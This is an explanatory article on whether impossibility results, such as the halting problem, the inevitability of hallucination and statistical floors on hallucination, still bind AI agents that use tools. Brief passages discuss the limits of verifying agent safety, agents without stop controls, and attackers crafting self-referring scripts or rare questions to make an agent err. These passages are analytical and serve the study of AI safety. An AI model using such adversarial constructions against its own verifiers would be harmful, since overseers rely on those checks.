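# When do impossibility results about AI stop applying to deployed tool-using systems?

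## What does an impossibility theorem about AI claim, and what is a tool-using agent?

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no system of a stated class can have a stated property under stated conditions. In logic, Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. In economics, Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule satisfies every one of a short list of reasonable conditions. AI researchers have since collected dozens more. Some concern truthfulness, such as the result that no language model avoids every false statement. Others concern learning what people want or checking a program before it runs.

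Most of these proofs describe a closed model, meaning a trained model that maps an input to an output with no tools, outside memory or later correction. Many AI products now in use are agents, in which ordinary software calls a model repeatedly and lets it search the web, run code, keep notes and take actions. Whether a proof about the model still applies to the agent depends on details that people tend to leave out when they quote the result.

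### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, given the text of a program and an input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. No program does this correctly for every program and every input. The result goes back to a paper that Alan Turing published in 1937, though the name "halting problem" dates from the 1950s. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves it in about two lines. The next paragraph goes through the proof more slowly.

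Suppose a program D can read the text of any program P and any input x, always finishes, and reports correctly whether P stops on x. Then we can write another program, G, that reads the text of a program P and runs D to find out whether P stops when given its own text as input. G enters an endless loop if D answers "stops", and stops if D answers "runs forever". When G is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever D reports about it, so D is wrong about G, and no program can do what D was supposed to do.

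The proof uses diagonalisation, which lists all candidates and builds a case on which each one fails. Here, the candidates form a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text as input. An entry is 1 if the program stops on that input and 0 if it does not. G's row is the diagonal of this table with every entry flipped. It differs from row 1 in column 1, from row 2 in column 2, and so on, so it matches no row, although the table has a row for every program. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program answers it correctly for every input in finite time, and halting is the standard example.

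The theorem has four working parts:

- The class of systems: all programs, considered as candidates for D.
- The property: a correct yes or no on every program and input, without exception and without "I don't know".
- The information and time: D sees the full text of P and may take as long as it likes, short of forever. P may use unlimited time and memory.
- The order of "for every" and "there exists": for every candidate D, there exists a program on which D fails.

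People most often misread the last part. The theorem rules out a single program that gets every case right. It does not give a program on which every candidate fails, and no such program exists. For any one program and input, the correct answer is either "stops" or "runs forever", so either a trivial program that always prints "stops" or one that always prints "runs forever" gets that case right.

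Changing any of the other parts changes the result too. Whether P stops within T steps is decidable, because a checker can run P for T steps and see. However, Pérez-Acle proves, for rules about program behaviour in general, that a checker that is always right must use essentially all T steps on some programs. Halting is also decidable in principle if P has only finite memory, because a deterministic machine with finitely many configurations must eventually stop or repeat one. But a machine with a million on-off components has 2^1,000,000 possible configurations, a number of about 300,000 digits, so waiting for a repeat is impractical. Finally, useful checkers exist if they are allowed to decline to answer. For example, a tool called T2 has shown automatically that certain Windows device-driver routines always return.

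Another change that matters a lot for agents is adding an oracle, an outside source that answers a given kind of question correctly without the asker having to compute the answer. A program with an oracle for halting can settle in one step whether any ordinary program, one without the oracle, stops. But the class of programs now also includes those that consult the oracle. Rewriting G to use the oracle and repeating the same argument shows that no program in this larger class can decide halting for the whole class.

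A fixed oracle has questions and answers that are settled in advance and do not react to the system. Few of the sources an agent consults are oracles in this strict sense. A search engine can return wrong pages, and a person can misunderstand the question. A code interpreter is reliable, but it computes only what some program could have computed. But real sources often allow interaction. The system can ask, experiment or be corrected, so what it learns depends on what it does.

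### A model in a loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex works internally. The software around the model puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool call, which may be an answer or a question to the user. A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. These calls can change files on the user's machine, so the main product is often the edited code, which the final message reports.

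Codex keeps its requests to the model stateless, so each call includes the whole conversation so far, or a compressed version once it grows too long. The model inside the agent is therefore still close to the closed model of the theorems, taking in text and putting out text. The software around it provides the memory and the ability to act.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a similar loop. When asked to fix failing tests, the agent might run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. It can also search the web, start other agents that work on subtasks and report back, and ask the user questions. It saves notes for itself in a file, and the software loads part of that file at the start of each later session. The user can interrupt the agent at any time or send it a correction while it works.

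*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. To be included, a system had to work with little oversight, handle under-specified instructions, reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, and have write access to a computer. Write access is the sharpest difference between these systems and a chatbot, whose text does nothing until a person acts on it.

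A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent or a person does in every situation. For a coding agent, the situation is the whole record of requests and tool outputs so far, and the action is the next command or message. A reward function scores situations or actions to represent what someone wants. A crude one for the coding agent would give 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the project's owner would like the code.

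In theory, running a language model in a loop with external memory can expand what it is able to compute. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) starts from the fact that a deterministic language model with an input of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no other memory. Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory that stores values under names. A short program fetches the next prompt from memory, passes it to the model, extracts the assignments from the model's reply with simple text matching, and stores them. The prompts make the model follow, step by step, the rules of a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. A universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine, so the combined system is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry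 out any computation given enough time and memory. Schuurmans did not retrain the model, and kept the surrounding code too limited to be universal by itself.

### Lapses, moves, holds, begins

Giving a model tools can affect an impossibility theorem in four ways.

- The theorem *lapses* if tool use makes its premise false. No finite automaton can check whether an arbitrarily long row of brackets balances, but a model that can write and run a ten-line script can get the check done.
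- The theorem *moves* if tool use shifts the limit to another component. A halting oracle answers the old question and leaves the same question open for programs that use the oracle.
- The theorem *holds* if tool use leaves it intact. An agent that writes and runs programs, with no other help, is itself a program, so it cannot decide halting for all programs either.
- The theorem *begins* if tool use makes it apply where it did not before. Halting is decidable for a finite automaton, and Schuurmans's external memory takes the model out of that class and into the class that Turing's proof covers.

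Each verdict applies to a theorem paired with a particular kind of tool, so the halting theorem appears under three of the four verdicts. "Begins" is not strictly accurate in this example, because real agents have finite disks and time limits and, strictly speaking, Turing's proof covers no physical computer. These limits offer little practical escape from the theorem, because the number of possible states is still enormous, as with the million on-off components above.

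### How one survey sorts the theorems

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, gathered more than forty results and sorted them along two axes. One axis is the mechanism behind the impossibility. They trace nearly all of it to a mismatch of size, where something small has to stand in for something larger, and they distinguish five forms:

- Deduction: finite means have to settle infinitely many cases. Gödel's and Turing's theorems belong here, as does Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to nearly every question about what a program does. The proofs mostly use diagonalisation.
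- Indistinguishability: different causes produce the same data, so no amount of that data tells them apart. The limits on working out a person's preferences from behaviour fall under this heading.
- Induction: a finite record fits many explanations. The "no free lunch" theorems make this precise: averaged evenly over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well.
- Tradeoffs: several demands conflict, as in Arrow's theorem.
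- Intractability: a solution exists, but finding it takes too much time, memory or human attention.

The other axis is the domain. Symbolic results concern formal mathematical models, while data results concern systems that learn about the world from observations. An agent involves both, because it runs a learned model inside ordinary code.

The mechanism behind an impossibility result suggests which tools might help, although the survey does not use it for that purpose. Faster computation can ease the limits set by an intractability result, but not those set by a deductive one. New observations may resolve an indistinguishability, but only if they are of a new kind, because more of the same data would fit the rival explanations equally well. In a tradeoff, the demands themselves conflict, so it is hard to see what tool would help.

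The survey also shows that not every well-known impossibility result is a theorem. Its table marks several as unproven, including Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimise it. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some results rest on implicit assumptions that limit their use, such as Yampolskiy's own earlier argument that humanity cannot control a superior intelligence. That proof covers explicit control, in which the system takes every order literally, and it relies on orders that refer to themselves. It is a poor reason for special alarm about machines because, as the survey points out, it applies equally to control over humans, and even to a person's control over themselves.

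### "It is proved, so agents must be unsafe"

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) make this inference in *SoK*, a survey of agent security. They argue that agents with external memory and recursive tool use are Turing-complete, so predicting whether an agent will take some sensitive action amounts to solving the halting problem. Their example is an agent instructed to simulate an arbitrary machine and to delete the root directory if and only if that machine halts. A verifier that was right about every such agent would solve the halting problem. The argument is sound up to this point, at least for agents with unlimited time and memory. The paper then concludes, "This undecidability renders risk pre-quantification impossible."

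The verifier in the proof must give a definite verdict on every possible agent, whereas a company assessing a product needs to judge only one agent, with a known set of tools and permissions. The theorem does not prevent the company from settling for a probability or refusing to approve whatever it cannot check. Pérez-Acle proves a related result and stresses that it concerns the worst case and gives neither a probability of harm nor a reason to think that deployed agents fail. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs built to refer to themselves, the obstruction was "adversarial rather than typical". This is only moderately reassuring, because random programs are not much like the code an agent writes, and some people build adversarial cases on purpose.

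*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) goes much further. Universal approximators are families of functions, such as neural networks, with members that come as close as desired to any function in a very wide class. The paper lists constitutional AI (training a model to follow written principles) and debate between AI systems as catastrophic because they require universal approximation, dismisses interpretability research as self-defeating, and concludes that there are "no computational escape routes". The weak step is inferring catastrophe from flexibility, because the presence of dangerous functions in a family doesn't determine which function a given training process will produce or what the surrounding software will let it do.

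Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude more modestly from their whole collection that probabilistic guarantees are attainable but 100 per cent guarantees are not. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis on trustworthy AI, takes nearly the opposite view to the pessimists. It treats every impossibility result as a design specification that should yield a computable condition for when the limit applies, the loss from ignoring it, and a rule for engineers. Turing's theorem fits this scheme quite well, since it is a good reason to set time limits and to write critical code in restricted languages whose programs are easy to analyse. It is less clear that every theorem fits. According to the thesis, results whose only practical lesson is to avoid the problem would count against this view.

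### "Agents have tools, so the proof is irrelevant"

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a theorem because it assumes a closed model. If a deployed system breaks that assumption, the proof no longer applies to it, but the conclusion may still be true for another reason. Often the system has a similar limit elsewhere. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes this for retrieval, which means fetching documents and putting them into the model's prompt. Retrieval can reduce false statements, but it spreads the risk of error over finding, ranking and combining documents and presenting the result. A fetched document can also lend authority to a conclusion that it does not support.

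Tools also create new risks. A closed model's mistake produces wrong text, but Kasneci and Kasneci write that tool use turns an agent's mistakes into state changes, such as altered data, changed permissions and irreversible workflows. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can undo the edit, but Anthropic notes that this does not work for actions on remote databases or deployed services. Protections also vary between tools within one agent. The Codex sandbox, which restricts what commands can touch, covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. According to Bolin, tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

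Some theorems stop applying only if a person can answer questions or stop the agent, so anyone who relies on this exception has to check that the agent in question allows it. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of their 30 systems. Four others ran autonomously with no documented stop option. Two of the five browser agents gave users no way to intervene between the request and the result. Some systems may have a stop option that isn't documented, and the products may have changed since the end of 2025.

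## Does the proof that every language model hallucinates survive when the model can use tools?

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that every language model hallucinates on some input, whatever its architecture, training data or prompt. The proof uses the diagonal argument from the halting problem, with models in place of programs. It assumes almost nothing about how a model works, so it applies to better models too. Whether it applies to an agent depends on what the agent's tools do.

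### The theorem and its proof

Xu and colleagues define a language model as any total computable function from strings to strings, meaning a program that takes in a text, always finishes and returns a text. In their "formal world", a truth function f assigns exactly one correct output to every possible input. The model can train on any number of examples of f. It hallucinates with respect to f if, at every stage of training, its output is wrong for at least one input.

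This is stricter than the usual definition of a hallucination as a plausible falsehood. A correct answer in different words counts as a hallucination, and so does "I don't know" unless f gives that as the correct output.

The table works through the proof for three toy models whose inputs and outputs are numbers.

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (repeats the input) | **0** | 1 | 2 |
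| Model B (always answers 1) | 1 | **1** | 1 |
| Model C (doubles the input) | 0 | 2 | **4** |
| Truth f | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Truth g | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bold entries are the diagonal. Adding one to each gives the truth f, so A is wrong on input 0, B on input 1 and C on input 2. B is right on input 0 and C on input 1, but the proof needs only one error per model. The same construction works for infinitely many models and inputs.

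The models make more errors if the truth is g. On input 0, g is the smallest number that differs from A's answer. On input 1, it is the smallest number that differs from the answers of A and B, and on input 2, from the answers of all three. A is then wrong on every input, B on every input from 1 onwards, and C on every input from 2 onwards. If g is built the same way for an infinite list of models, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

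More training does not help, because Xu and colleagues give each model a separate row for every stage of its training. The model trains on examples of a truth that the proof builds from the model's own answers. To avoid circularity, the proof orders the rows so that a model trained on the first j inputs never comes before row j. By the time the proof reaches that model's row, it has already fixed the truth about those inputs.

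The theorem's result depends on whether a program can list the models it covers. A program can generate a list that includes every model running in polynomial time (within a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length), and there is a single computable truth on which every model on that list errs. No program can generate a list of exactly the total computable functions, so for the full class the theorem shows only that each model has some computable truth on which it errs infinitely often. No single computable truth makes all models err, because a model that computes that truth never errs on it.

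### Outside knowledge and the "oracle escape"

Xu and colleagues argue that a group of models working together is "essentially a single LLM", so their theorem still applies to it. But they reason that a model with outside knowledge, from tools such as search engines, code interpreters and calculators, receives information about the truth by a route other than training examples. They conclude that the theorem is "inapplicable herein", though they leave open how well this remedy works at scale. Grouping these three tools together is odd, because a calculator has more in common with a second model than with a search engine.

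Shi, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, go further. (They are a different team from the Shi, Du and colleagues who surveyed agent security.) They model retrieval as an oracle and claim that it gives an "absolute escape". According to their theorem, there is a truth on which every unaided model hallucinates but a model with the oracle never does. The proof has two parts:

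- For any unaided model, they construct a question about the model's own output. They then define the oracle's reply to be that the answer is *not* what the model outputs. The truth is whatever the oracle returns, so the model is wrong.
- The model with the oracle passes every question to it and copies the reply. Its output always equals the truth.

The second part is true by definition, just as any model without tools gets a perfect score if truth is defined as whatever that model outputs. An oracle can supply truths that no program computes, as the halting oracle does, but in both cases the diagonal argument applies again to the systems that use the oracle.

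Experiments in the same paper show that retrieval falls short of an oracle. Shi and colleagues gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, a searchable collection of invented scientific facts, including one that described the element "Aurorium" as a room-temperature superconductor. The collection defined the truth, as the oracle does in the theorem. Retrieval alone reached only about 98.6 per cent accuracy over 1,000 queries and scored 76.5 per cent in a test of robustness to 15 per cent noise in the data.

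### Why computable tools do not help

The proof still applies to an agent that has a limited number of steps and uses only tools that a program can replicate, such as calculators, code interpreters and other language models. A single program can take the user's question, run the model and each tool it calls, feed the results back to the model and return the final answer. This program always finishes and maps text to text, so it is a language model in the sense of Xu and colleagues, and their theorem shows that it errs on some ground truth.

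A tool can remove every error a system makes about a particular subject, but the theorem still applies to the system. In the toy table, suppose model B gets a calculator that computes f. The combined system, D, answers 1, 2 and 5 on the first three inputs and makes no errors about f. But D is also a fourth row in the table. If D answers 7 on input 3, then A, B, C and D all make at least one error when the truth is a new function that starts 1, 2, 5, 8.

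*When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a precise version of this merging step for models and tools with finite memory. The proof builds a single system without tools, whose state records the states of both the model and the tool. This merged system gives the same output on every input as the original model with its tool. If the tool has |M| possible states, the merged system needs only about log₂|M| extra bits of memory. The paper concludes that such a tool may change efficiency but "never the class of computable behaviors".

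Unlimited memory enlarges that class, as in Schuurmans's construction, and *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) contains a similar result for more realistic agents with fast, simple tools. But the theorem of Xu and colleagues covers any program that always finishes, so it still applies to agents with this extra power.

Tools are still useful in practice. In experiments by Xu and colleagues in 2023 and 2024, every model tested, including two versions of GPT-4, failed to list all 128 seven-letter strings made from the letters a and b, which a short script can print immediately.

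### Information that the system does not compute

The diagonal proof fails when an agent with a working thermometer is asked how warm the room is now. The proof first fixes the system's answer and then chooses a truth that differs from it. Here the answer cannot be fixed first, because changing the room's temperature changes the reading, which changes the answer. The system's output is therefore not a computable function of the question alone.

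Even a small amount of outside information can matter. Zubić and colleagues require a tool's starting memory to be produced from the input by a simple finite process. Without that condition, they point out, a single stored bit could hold the answer to an undecidable question about the input.

The information a tool supplies also has to be relevant to the question. A random number generator doesn't help, even though the system did not compute its output. Shi and colleagues extend the diagonal argument to models that answer at random by choosing a ground truth that excludes the answer the model is most likely to give. With n possible answers, the model then errs with probability at least 1/n. The theorem also still applies to a system that reads a saved file, even if the file records real measurements. The file is finite, so a program could contain it, and a ground truth built by the diagonal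 argument can agree with everything in the file and differ from the system's answers elsewhere.

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) similarly distinguishes deterministic environments from stochastic ones. In a deterministic environment, such as a code sandbox, a local file system or a fixed database, the same action in the same state always has the same result. A stochastic environment includes things whose responses the system cannot predict or reproduce, such as a live web service, a file that other processes are changing, or a noisy physical device. Any tool that takes an agent outside the theorem's scope will be stochastic, but so will tools that only add noise.

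Live sources can also be wrong. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) models human judgement, search results and sensor readings as a "stochastic oracle", which draws a fresh, independent reply each time, even to a repeated question. Under that assumption, repeating a question improves accuracy. If each reply to a yes-or-no question is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority of three replies is right about 97 per cent of the time. But real errors are often not independent, since a web page with a wrong date has the same wrong date on every visit. A source also helps only with questions it has information about, so a thermometer does not help an agent decide which programs halt.

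### How little the theorem asserts

The theorem guarantees an error on some input, or on infinitely many, but it does not give an error rate or show that anyone will ask those questions. Even an infinite set of inputs can make up a tiny share of the questions people ask. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the proof and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", but the proof does not support that conclusion.

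The theorem also concerns a model that must be correct for every computable truth. For narrower tasks, Xu and colleagues prove that some model can learn the truth without error from finitely many examples, if the truth belongs to a list of total computable functions that a program can generate. One such model goes down the list and uses the first function that fits all the examples so far. Suitable examples eventually rule out the wrong functions ahead of the true one.

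The diagonal proof relies on a truth contrived to contradict a particular model, and one can fairly object that the real world is not arranged that way. But the conclusion does not depend on a contrived truth. Whether a given program halts is a fixed fact, and Imamura (2026) points out in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* that, because halting is undecidable, a computable system that must answer yes or no to every such question gets some of them wrong. It must get infinitely many wrong, because a finite number of errors could be corrected with a lookup table, and the resulting program would decide halting.

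### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and even strengthen it. They show that there is a single truth, necessarily one that no program computes, on which every model errs infinitely often. They then prove that this is compatible with a very low error rate. For any truth and any probability distribution over questions, enough good training data and a suitable training method make the probability of a hallucination as small as desired. (Strictly, this happens with a probability as close to 1 as desired, since the training data could be an unlucky sample.)

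A version of their example shows why the two results do not conflict. The questions are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and question i comes up with probability (1/2)^i. A model that is wrong on every question after the twentieth makes infinitely many errors, but the probability that one of those questions comes up is (1/2)^20, about one in a million.

The proof uses a deliberately crude training method called the Rote Memorizer. The method sets a length such that longer questions are rare. There are only finitely many shorter questions, so a large enough sample contains nearly all of those that are at all likely to come up. The model stores the sampled answers to these questions, repeats them when asked, and returns an empty text for everything else.

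The result assumes that the training answers are correct and that the questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training. It can also require an enormous amount of data. Suzuki and colleagues' formula already requires more than 10^30 examples for an alphabet of 27 characters and a cut-off at 20 characters, and they show that no method can do much better without assumptions about the structure of language. They do not propose using the memoriser, but conclude that if hallucinations are a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. That seems right, but it does not show that errors will become rare in real systems, whose error rates depend on other limits related to their training data.

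The reassurance is weaker for agents than for chatbots. An attacker can choose questions from the rare set. An agent's own actions affect what it encounters next, which may be unlike anything in its training. Errors also accumulate over long tasks, so an error rate of one in a million per answer becomes about one in a thousand for a task that needs 1,000 correct answers.

### Systems that may decline to answer

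Xu and colleagues note that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Imamura shows that there is a limit to how much a system can answer without ever being wrong. No program that always finishes says yes to every statement that standard axioms of arithmetic prove and no to every statement that they refute. A system that always finishes and is never wrong must therefore abstain on some statements that have a proof or a refutation.

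A program that may run forever can avoid this limit by searching for a proof and a refutation at the same time, answering if it finds one and otherwise never stopping. A deployed agent with a time limit can't do this. A halting oracle doesn't remove the limit either, because Imamura uses a harder pair of sets to prove the same result for systems that have one. But the limit does disappear in some narrower fields, such as arithmetic with addition and no multiplication, where a program can in principle settle every statement.

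Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, compare a system that never errs with the people who use it. They give three familiar words strict meanings:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may abstain, but any answer that it has some chance of giving must be right.
- A group of people *trusts* a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. The grounds for this assumption don't matter.
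- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, for every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution, it has some chance of solving the problem too.

They prove that no system has all three properties. Let A be a system that examines programs and outputs "well-behaved" (the program stops on every input), "not well-behaved" or "don't know". The simplest version of the proof assumes that A always finishes. It uses a program, Gödel_program, that runs A on Gödel_program's own text. If A outputs "well-behaved", Gödel_program loops forever. Otherwise it stops at once.

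If A is accurate, it cannot output "well-behaved" here, because the program would then loop and the claim would be false. So the program stops, which makes it well-behaved. Anyone who trusts A can reach this conclusion by the same argument, but A cannot output it.

The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to finish. In this version, Gödel_program takes a program P and a supposed record of A's run on P, and checks the record step by step instead of running A. This check takes a finite time. If the record is genuine and ends in "well-behaved", Gödel_program runs P on that same input and returns the result with "Not" in front. Otherwise it stops. If A is accurate, P stops whenever a genuine record ends in "well-behaved", so Gödel_program always stops. Now suppose a genuine record of A's run on Gödel_program ended in "well-behaved". Given its own text and that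 record, Gödel_program would have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible.

The people in Panigrahy and Sharan's proof know something that A cannot output, but only because they assume that A is accurate. If A is not accurate, their reasoning fails too. A second AI system that made the same assumption could also reach the conclusion. Unlike John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematicians can see truths that no machine can, Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that humans are better reasoners in general.

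The definition of human-level reasoning is very demanding, since a system fails it by missing a single problem. A person would arguably fail it too if a program could look up that person's verdict and do the opposite. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of problems.

They also show that the conflict remains under weaker requirements. Suppose a system only has to be calibrated, meaning that the probability it gives that a program halts must be within 0.25 of the true probability. If such a system always finishes, there is a program that halts with probability at least 0.99 on which the system always abstains. A similar result holds with time limits. For any number of steps T, there is a program with a short proof that it does not halt within T steps, but an accurate system outputs "don't know" about it unless the system itself runs for nearly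 T steps.

Retraining A to recognise its own Gödel_program does not solve the problem, because the retrained system has a Gödel_program of its own. The same reasoning applies to an agent that can ask a person for help. If a script can call the agent and do the opposite of its verdict, the agent and the person together cannot give a correct verdict on that script.

A system that never errs must leave some questions unanswered, including some that its users can answer. How much this matters in practice depends on how often such self-referring cases arise. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that they may not be far-fetched for general-purpose systems. A coding agent might well review a script that calls the same agent. A script that also reverses the agent's verdict is much less likely to arise by accident, though an attacker could write one.

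### Verdicts

The result of Suzuki and colleagues is a guarantee and not an impossibility theorem, so the four verdicts do not apply to it. For an agent, it is only as good as the match between the questions in training and those in use. The verdicts on the impossibility theorems are:

| Theorem | With computable tools | With outside sources |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: every model errs on some input | Holds | Lapses for questions that a correct live source settles. With a fixed oracle, it moves to the class of systems that use the oracle. |
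| Shi and colleagues: every unaided model errs on a truth that an oracle defines | Holds | Lapses with a perfect oracle, by definition. Real retrieval is not one. |
| Imamura: a system that never errs must abstain on some questions that have a proof or refutation | Holds | Moves to a harder set of questions if the system has a halting oracle. |
| Panigrahy and Sharan: an accurate, trusted system misses something that its users can prove | Holds | Moves to the larger system, if a program can call that system and invert its verdict. |

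## How far does the statistical floor on hallucination bind a system that can search or decline to answer?

The diagonal proof guarantees that a model makes errors, but it gives no error rate. A second group of theorems puts a floor on how often a model states falsehoods just after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Anyone with access to the training data can estimate this floor by counting.

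### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study arbitrary facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as who had a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. They see no statistical reason for a model to make errors in arithmetic, because it can learn the rules.

Suppose a model trains on n true statements of the arbitrary kind, drawn independently from one source. The *missing mass* is the probability that the next statement from that source is one the model has never seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated it as the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n. This works because a training statement removed at random is new compared with the remaining ones exactly when it appeared only once.

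The other ingredient is calibration, which means probabilities match frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain. A text generator is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability occur about that often, on average, in natural text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration.

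If 20 per cent of natural statements are new, a calibrated model has to produce new statements roughly that often too. It has no means of telling which new statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of its new statements are false. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent over possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

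The last two terms are tiny when there are many falsehoods and the training set is large. The proof also assumes regularity, meaning that all unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true.

The floor varies with the kind of fact. Perhaps half of all posts about people's lunches describe something mentioned nowhere else, which would put the floor near one half. Books and articles are usually mentioned many times, so their floor is close to zero, yet language models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one possible cause. If so, looking titles up in a database would help, even one containing only the training data.

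### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extend the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". They show that anyone with a calibrated model that rarely generates errors could also use it to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Where judging validity is hard, generating valid text must therefore be hard too. Their Theorem 1 is:

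err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- V is the set of plausible texts that are valid, including "I don't know", and E is the set of plausible texts that contain an error. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- err is the probability that the model generates a text in E.
- err_iiv is the error rate on an "is it valid?" test. Half of the test items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the source of the training data, and half are drawn evenly from E. The model acts as the judge: an item counts as valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|.
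- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above this threshold and their total frequency in the source.

The judge in the proof can make two kinds of mistake. One is accepting a text that contains an error. Such a text had a probability of 1/(2|E|) of appearing in the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so mistakes of this kind add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

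The judge can also reject valid texts. If the rejected texts make up a share r of the source, they add r/2 to err_iiv. The model must then put at least r − δ of its output below the threshold. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that, because there are at most |V| of them, each with probability at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least r − δ − |V|/|E|, consists of errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

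If a person's birthday never appeared in training, the correct date is independent of everything the model learned. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* therefore imagines that someone draws the date only after training has finished. However the model judges the 365 dates, its expected error rate on the test is then one half, and twice one half is one. Unseen birthdays thus contribute their whole share of the questions to the floor. This gives a more specific bound, which again holds with a probability of at least 99 per cent:

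err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and sr is the number of questions answered exactly once in training, divided by N. |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and the formula uses the smallest |E_c| across all questions. For birthday questions, |E_c| is always 364.

Suppose the training data contain a billion birthday examples, and 200 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. Then sr is 20 per cent. The second term subtracts about 0.55 percentage points and the third about 0.5, so a perfectly calibrated model gives a wrong date for at least 18.9 per cent of birthday questions. Kalai and colleagues round this to 20 per cent. With only a million examples, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the floor falls to about 8 per cent.

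Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every birthday in its training data, including those that appear only once, and errs only on people it has never read about. Its error rate is at most about 20 per cent in the billion-example case, so the floor could not be much higher.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data does not remove the floor. A calibrated model learns to say "I don't know" as often as the phrase appears in the training text, but not necessarily when it lacks the answer.

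### Which premises further training, abstention and search break

The floor applies to a calibrated pretrained model that does not look anything up. The theorems also assume that the training data contain no errors and that questions come from the same source as the training examples, but Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these assumptions do not hold.

Further training can worsen a model's calibration. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's curves for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which show larger calibration errors after reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) than before. Theorem 1 holds for every model, but a large miscalibration term δ can lower the floor to zero. For a model that always says "I don't know", δ exactly cancels the bound's first term.

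Calibration here concerns the text a model generates, not the confidence it reports. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that hallucinates every answer and always reports 0 per cent confidence has no calibration error in its reported confidence. A model can also judge its chances of being right well and use that judgement to decide when to abstain, but abstaining makes its text less like the training data.

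Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use a simpler quantity, the probability that a model "innovates", meaning that it says something that was not in its training data. If the training data are all true, every hallucination is an innovation. They prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates.

The reasoning needs only two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions: there are at most K facts, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data. Each of the |U| unseen statements is then true with probability at most K/|U|, which is tiny. So almost every new statement the model generates is false, whether or not the model is calibrated. More training data does not help if the model keeps generating unseen statements at the same rate.

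Abstention also avoids this floor, because a model that only repeats what it has read and otherwise declines to answer never generates new claims, but it leaves some questions unanswered.

Search breaks the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. An agent that finds an obituary can state a birthday that was not in its training data and have good grounds for it. Kalai and Vempala note that there is no clear statistical reason for a model to misreport a document it has been given, since the output can be checked against the document. Models do misreport documents, but the statistical floor does not cause those errors.

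Search does not help with a birthday that no accessible source records, so an agent that answers anyway must still guess among 365 dates. An agent can also fail to search. Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for (Production Guild of Great Britain) and got three different wrong answers, apparently without a web search.

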